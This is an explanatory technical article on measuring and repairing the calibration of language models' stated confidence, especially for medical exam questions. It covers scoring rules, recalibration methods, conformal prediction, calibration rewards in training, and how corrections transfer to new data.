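The formula comes from a rule under which a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold t, and loses t/(1 − t) points if the answer is wrong. BAS averages the score over every threshold from 0 to 1, weighted equally. A model with confidence s answers at thresholds from 0 to s and abstains above that. If it is right, it earns one point at each threshold where it answers, which averages to s. If it is wrong, it loses the area under t/(1 − t) from 0 to s, which is −s − ln(1 − s).

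If a model gives an answer with confidence s and the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s). This is highest at s = p, so a model does best by giving its true chance of being right. The penalty for a wrong answer rises steeply near certainty, with a score of −0.19 at a confidence of 0.5, −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99.

BAS separates the two invented cases that have the same ECE.

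| | BAS, original labels | BAS, relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Groups 95% and 25% right | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Both groups 60% right | −0.25 | 0.23 |

A model that always abstained would score 0, so in the second case, following the original confidence is worse, on average across all thresholds, than having no answers at all. Relabelling helps both models, but only the first still benefits from a ranking.

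LLaMA-3.3-70B and Mistral Medium show the difference on real questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they score almost the same on the usual measures.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Area under the risk–coverage curve | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | 0.75 | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | 0.74 | −1.26 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the gap in BAS to wrong answers with a stated confidence close to 1, which LLaMA-3.3-70B gave more often. ECE barely reflects these answers because it depends on average confidence within each bin. Suppose one model gives 100 wrong answers, each with a confidence of 0.9, and another gives 50 wrong answers at 0.8 and 50 at 1. Both have an ECE of 0.90, but the first has a BAS of −1.40 and the second about −4.5.

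The published averages support this explanation. If both models were overconfident in every bin, their mean confidences were about 0.875 and 0.890. If each model had given every answer its mean confidence, BAS would have been about −0.80 for LLaMA-3.3-70B and −0.87 for Mistral Medium. Average confidence therefore can't explain why LLaMA-3.3-70B scored so much worse.

The size of the gap depends partly on how a study handles a confidence of exactly 1. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single wrong answer at that confidence would make BAS minus infinity. The researchers replaced 1 with 0.9999, which gives such an answer a score of −8.2, whereas 0.99 would have given it −3.6. Models often write "100%", so two studies that use different replacements could report quite different scores.

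On MedQA, LLaMA-3.3-70B and Mistral Medium both had a BAS of 0.57. If LLaMA had given every answer a confidence of 0.84, its accuracy on that exam, it would have scored 0.55, and the same calculation gives 0.56 for Mistral. The low ECEs of 0.036 and 0.064 suggest that the models' stated confidence was at about the right level, but by BAS it was only slightly more useful than giving every answer the same confidence, which wouldn't rank the answers at all.

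Weighting every threshold equally may not suit medicine, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a right one does good. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried weights that favour high thresholds. On MedQA, GPT-4o and Grok-3 had almost the same accuracy and similar standard scores, 0.70 and 0.73. With weights proportional to t², GPT-4o's score fell to 0.47 and Grok-3's to 0.56. Grok-3 had the higher ECE, 0.059 compared with 0.035, so a hospital choosing by ECE alone would have picked GPT-4o, which did worse when high thresholds counted more.

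## What recalibration and retraining can repair

Users who have questions with known answers can use them to learn a correction to a model's confidence without changing the model. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression are common methods for this *recalibration*. Retraining instead changes the model so that it gives different confidence.

### Temperature scaling

An LLM computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number T before the conversion:

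probability of option k = exp(z_k / T) / sum over all options j of exp(z_j / T)

where z_k is the logit of option k. A T above 1 evens out the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. The temperature setting that makes a model's output more random does the same calculation, but here it changes only the confidence in an answer that the model has already chosen.

Suppose four options have the logits 4, 1, 0 and 0. At T = 1, the top option has a probability of 0.92. At T = 2.5, the logits become 1.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, and the top option's probability falls to 0.59. It is still the top option, because dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps their order.

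Researchers choose the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on the questions with known answers. For an overconfident model, T is above 1, which partly undoes the sharpening that post-training can cause.

Temperature scaling can slightly change the order of confidence across questions. Another question, with the logits 2, 0, −8 and −8, has a top-option probability of 0.88 at T = 1, below the first question's 0.92. At T = 2.5 its top option has 0.67, above the first question's 0.59. The order reverses because the first question has three alternatives that gain probability as T rises, while the other has only one serious alternative. Temperature scaling can therefore change the AUROC a little when there are more than two options.

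### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression needs only the confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right, so it also works on stated confidence. It replaces the raw confidence values with the corrected values that give the lowest Brier score on questions with known answers, on the condition that a higher raw confidence never gets a lower corrected one.

| Raw confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Corrected confidence |
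|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.85 | 50 | 32 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 28 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In this invented example, answers at 0.85 were right more often than answers at 0.90, which breaks the condition. The method merges the two groups and assigns both the combined accuracy, 60 out of 100. It never reverses the order of two answers, but merging creates ties, which can change the AUROC slightly.

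This flexibility is a disadvantage when there are few known answers. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to estimate from the internal activity of four small models whether an answer to a MedQA question was correct. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve, reduced the probes' average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135. Isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234, probably because about 100 statements were too few to fit a flexible curve.

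Platt scaling and isotonic regression did about equally well on medical image questions. Byun and colleagues applied them to the stated confidence of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On closed questions, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.243 to 0.038, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.029. The adaptive calibration error fell less, to about 0.10, so the size of the remaining error depends on the binning.

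### One temperature on English and Arabic exams

Mariya tested temperature scaling on Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, using the English questions from MedMCQA and 4,927 Arabic questions from MedAraBench. The study fitted T on a random half of the questions, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this 20 times.

| Model and exam | Accuracy | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC | Wrong among the most confident 20% |
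|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.561 | 8.7 | 0.388 | 0.068 | 0.734 | 9.8% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.430 | 10.9 | 0.487 | 0.035 | 0.646 | 35.4% |
| Jais, English | 0.369 | 3.4 | 0.244 | 0.042 | 0.600 | 44.8% |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.308 | 5.7 | 0.308 | 0.042 | 0.579 | 54.3% |

Scaling confidence by a single number removed 82% to 93% of the expected calibration error (ECE). But the highest remaining ECE was Qwen's on the English questions, where confidence was by far the most useful for choosing which answers to trust. Selective answering helped much less elsewhere because confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Jais's ECE on the Arabic questions became so low because scaling moved almost all of its answers to a confidence of about 0.3, close to its overall accuracy.

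Jais also chose option C for 60% of the Arabic questions, although C was right for only 24%. Such a bias can raise confidence in C regardless of the question, but it doesn't explain the poor ranking by itself. When Mariya counted only the probabilities of Latin letters, not their Arabic equivalents, the share of C answers fell to 28.5% but the AUROC barely changed.

Scaling with a single temperature also leaves some answers underconfident and others overconfident. In one of the test halves, Qwen's 169 most confident English answers had a mean confidence of 0.83 after scaling but were right 92% of the time. Another 277 answers had a mean confidence of 0.45 and were right 36% of the time. Raising the temperature would reduce the overconfidence in the second group but make the first group more underconfident. A clinic that accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 would have accepted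 none.

The two exams differ in subject, level and number of options, so the higher temperatures in Arabic don't show that the language caused more overconfidence.

### Conformal prediction

With a target of 90%, the usual version of conformal prediction, called *split* conformal prediction, builds its sets of options like this:

1. Take a number of questions with known answers. For each, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right option, whether or not the model chose it.
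2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. With m questions, the threshold q is the score in position 0.9 × (m + 1), rounded up. With 99 questions, it is the 90th score.
3. For a new question, return every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives the four options probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the set has one option. With 0.62, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.05, the set has two options, and with 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, it has all four.

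The method works because, when the score for a new question from the same source is ranked with the 99 known scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. This doesn't require calibrated probabilities, and in Mariya's tests temperature scaling hardly changed the average size of the sets.

The sets came within 0.006 of their target in all 24 combinations of model, language, target, and raw or scaled probabilities. Whether they were useful depended on the model's accuracy. The table gives the results for a 90% target with scaled probabilities.

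| Model and exam | Average share of options in the set | Sets with one option | Sets with every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 63% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 86% | 1% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 89% | 0.2% | 67% |

Randomly chosen sets would need to include 90% of the options to reach the same target, so Jais's sets were barely better than random ones. A lower target makes the sets smaller. With a target of 80%, Qwen's English sets averaged 1.85 options instead of 2.51.

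The 90% is also an average over all questions. A set with every option always contains the right answer, so smaller sets can miss more than 10% of the time without lowering the average below 90%. When Qwen's set had only one option, which is when a user would be most tempted to act on it, that option was right for 86.7% of the English questions and 78.1% of the Arabic ones.

### Several candidates and isotonic regression on SimpleQA

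For LLaMA-3.3-70B, the most striking repair comes from outside medicine. Wu and colleagues tried two repairs on SimpleQA, where the model's ECE was 68.1%.

One change to the prompt had the model list three candidate answers with a probability for each, and the researchers used the most probable. This raised its BAS, a score that penalizes confident errors, from −2.97 to −0.25. Asking the model to reconsider its confidence in a separate step raised BAS only to −2.05. Accuracy and the ranking of answers stayed much the same across the prompts, so listing candidates mainly lowered the model's confidence.

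The other was isotonic regression, fitted on 1,000 questions and tested on another 1,000. It cut the ECE to 1.5% and raised BAS to 0.024. But giving every answer a confidence of 0.194, the model's accuracy, would have raised it to 0.020. Nearly all of the improvement in BAS therefore came from learning the model's overall accuracy, and the corrected confidence gives little further information about any particular answer.

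Byun and colleagues also found that recalibration reduces calibration error more than prompting does on medical image questions. For open questions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.356 with their best-known variant of candidate listing, while Platt scaling and isotonic regression brought it to about 0.04.

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of known answers for another model, GPT-oss-120B, whose ECE on SimpleQA was 64.2% before correction. Fitting on 1,000 questions reduced it to 6.0%, and fitting on 50 reduced it to 6.3%. With 25 questions it was 13.7%, and with ten it was 23.9%. This result differs from that for the probes, which had about 100 known answers, perhaps because stated confidence takes only a few round values, which leaves isotonic regression fewer steps to fit.

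### Training with a reward for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers ignores stated confidence. One remedy is to have the model state its confidence during training and to use the Brier score in its reward.

Used alone, this reward can favor a wrong answer over one that is probably right. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, and c the stated confidence. The reward is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. The average reward is highest when c = p, where it equals −p(1 − p), or −0.24 when p is 0.6. A model that gives only answers certain to be wrong, each with a confidence of 0, is perfectly calibrated and gets the highest possible reward, 0, although its answers are useless.

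Tan, Lin and colleagues compared several rewards in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026) to see when this happens. The table shows four of them, with the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training. The model was trained on questions about supplied texts, and the researchers had removed some of the texts to make the questions harder.

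| Reward | If right | If wrong | Best average reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | p | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −p(1 − p) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | p(2p − 1) | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | p² | 63.2% | 20.3% |

When the Brier score has twice its ordinary weight, the best average reward is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so a model does better by giving up on those questions. As this predicts, accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions. With the ordinary weight, the best average reward is p², which is never negative, and accuracy was about the same as when the reward was correctness only. Log loss alone failed in the same way as the Brier score alone.

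The loss of accuracy is hard to predict. Doubling the Brier weight barely reduced accuracy on one set of maths questions but brought it close to zero on another.

Models trained on correctness alone were generally the most overconfident, while rewarding correctness plus the Brier score left Qwen2.5-3B well calibrated on the maths set where the researchers plotted its confidence in detail. They also tried a reward with the same formula as BAS, which gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly, and it also produced good calibration on that set. But on the harder maths set, accuracy was 30% to 43% lower than with correctness only, depending on difficulty, so a sound formula evidently doesn't guarantee that training works.

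None of these questions was medical, and the models had only about 2 to 4 billion parameters. The comparison is a good guide to which rewards to avoid, but not to how well calibrated a large medical model would be after such training.

### When the correction meets new questions

In nearly all of these tests, researchers fitted and checked the correction on questions from the same source. Such results don't show whether a correction fitted to exam questions will work for a hospital's own patients.

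A correction fitted on one benchmark could make calibration much worse on another. LLaMA-3.3-70B probably stated similar confidence on SimpleQA and MedQA, although it was right far more often on MedQA. A correction fitted on SimpleQA lowers that confidence to roughly 0.2. On MedQA, this would make the model underconfident by about 0.64, whereas its uncorrected ECE there was only 0.036. A correction fitted on MedQA would leave most of the overconfidence on SimpleQA in place.

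The same problem can arise between specialties within one exam. Mariya's conformal sets for Qwen were built to contain the right option 90% of the time, but they did so for only 78% of the 128 Arabic surgery questions. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The method allows such gaps because higher coverage in other subjects can bring the average up to the target.

No published study seems to have fitted a temperature on one medical exam and tested it on another. The closest evidence is about how well a confidence signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness* trained probes on MedQA, and their AUROC fell by 0.03 on average when some specialties were held out of the training. It fell by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, where it was between 0.52 and 0.60 (0.5 is chance). Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of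 MedQA made no difference, so the researchers suspect that the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong options are written. Recalibration couldn't repair this loss, because it adjusts confidence scores without making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Setting a confidence cutoff on easy questions and using it on hard ones is more dangerous than the reverse. *SCOPE* (2026) studied language models that judge other models' replies, and set a cutoff so that at most 10% of accepted judgments would be wrong. When the cutoff came from an easier benchmark, the error rate on harder ones reached 20%. When it came from a harder benchmark, the error rate on easier ones was only 3.5% to 6.7%, but the cutoff rejected judgments that users could have accepted. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that corrections for maths questions also transfer unevenly between datasets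 and between models.

A correction can even be worse than none. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one version of the proposed method was well calibrated on familiar kinds of question, but it did worse than raw token probabilities after a move from one set of maths questions to another.

Retraining doesn't remove the problem. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on another. The best method had an average calibration error of 0.067. However, label smoothing, which trains a model to be less than fully certain, had errors of up to 1.0, the worst possible value.

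Evidence on moving models between hospitals comes from medical image classifiers, not language models. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks to find a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They fitted the temperatures on images from the same source as the training images, then tested the networks on X-rays from another hospital system. Across the four combinations of network and condition, ECE changed by at most 0.006, while mean confidence in wrong predictions rose by 0.03 to 0.04.

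The networks' underconfidence on the 202 images used for fitting helps explain that rise. It led to temperatures below 1, which raise the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong. More importantly, better calibration elsewhere didn't compensate for the rise. In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, a study of retinal photographs, models had an ECE of about 0.02 on internal images after temperature scaling. On external images, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points in most bins.

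Choosing the recalibration method that works best on familiar data doesn't solve this either. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked methods for medical vision-language models on familiar data and again on outside data. In 30 such comparisons, the two rankings agreed no more than they would by chance.

### How many local questions a hospital needs

The remedy is to fit the correction on local questions, which someone must first answer and check. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, June 2026) examined how much this work helps. The study tested five vision-language models on three sets of medical image questions and looked for a confidence cutoff above which at most 20% of answers would be wrong. The cutoff had to be statistically guaranteed, at 95% confidence, to hold for new questions of the same kind.

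Cutoffs without such a guarantee often failed. With a fixed cutoff of 0.8, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong in 12 of the 28 cases where any were accepted. Choosing the most lenient cutoff that met the limit on the local questions failed in 53% of cases, because such a cutoff often meets the limit on those questions only by chance. Cutoffs with the guarantee failed in one case out of 210.

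The confidence came from probes trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers compared different ways of using 1,000 local questions about X-rays and other scans. The table gives results for their best probe, with one guarantee covering all five models.

| Use of the 1,000 questions | Answers accepted without review |
|---|---|
| All to set the cutoff | 6.8% |
| Half for Platt scaling of each model, half to set the cutoff | 15.0% |
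| Half to retrain the probe, half to set the cutoff | 37.6% |

Platt scaling probably helped by putting the five models on a common scale. For a single model, it would normally keep the answers in the same order, so a cutoff couldn't select better answers than before. Retraining the probe improved the ranking. The probe partly learned which kinds of question the models get right, since a classifier that read only the question, without the image or the answer, ranked answers better than the original probe did.

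Retraining isn't always the better use of the questions. When all 500 were used to set the cutoff for Qwen3-VL-8B, 48.7% of its answers were accepted, compared with only 5.1% when half were used for retraining. The model's confidence was already good, so it gained more from a precise cutoff.

Harder material needs more questions for a smaller benefit. On pathology images, setting a cutoff alone achieved nothing, however many questions were used, and retraining with 2,500 questions let through 11.4% of answers. With 250 questions or fewer, no cutoff covering all five models met the guarantee on any of the three sets. Nothing met a limit of 5% errors, which would still be high for many medical decisions, even for a single model with the largest number of questions.

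These budgets are far larger than the 50 questions that were enough to correct GPT-oss-120B's average confidence on SimpleQA. A guarantee about the error rate among the most confident answers needs more questions with known answers, because only the answers above the cutoff count as evidence. The guarantee covers only questions like the ones used to set the cutoff. Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn that it no longer holds after a change of scanner, case mix or question style, and the hospital then has to label new questions and set the cutoff again.
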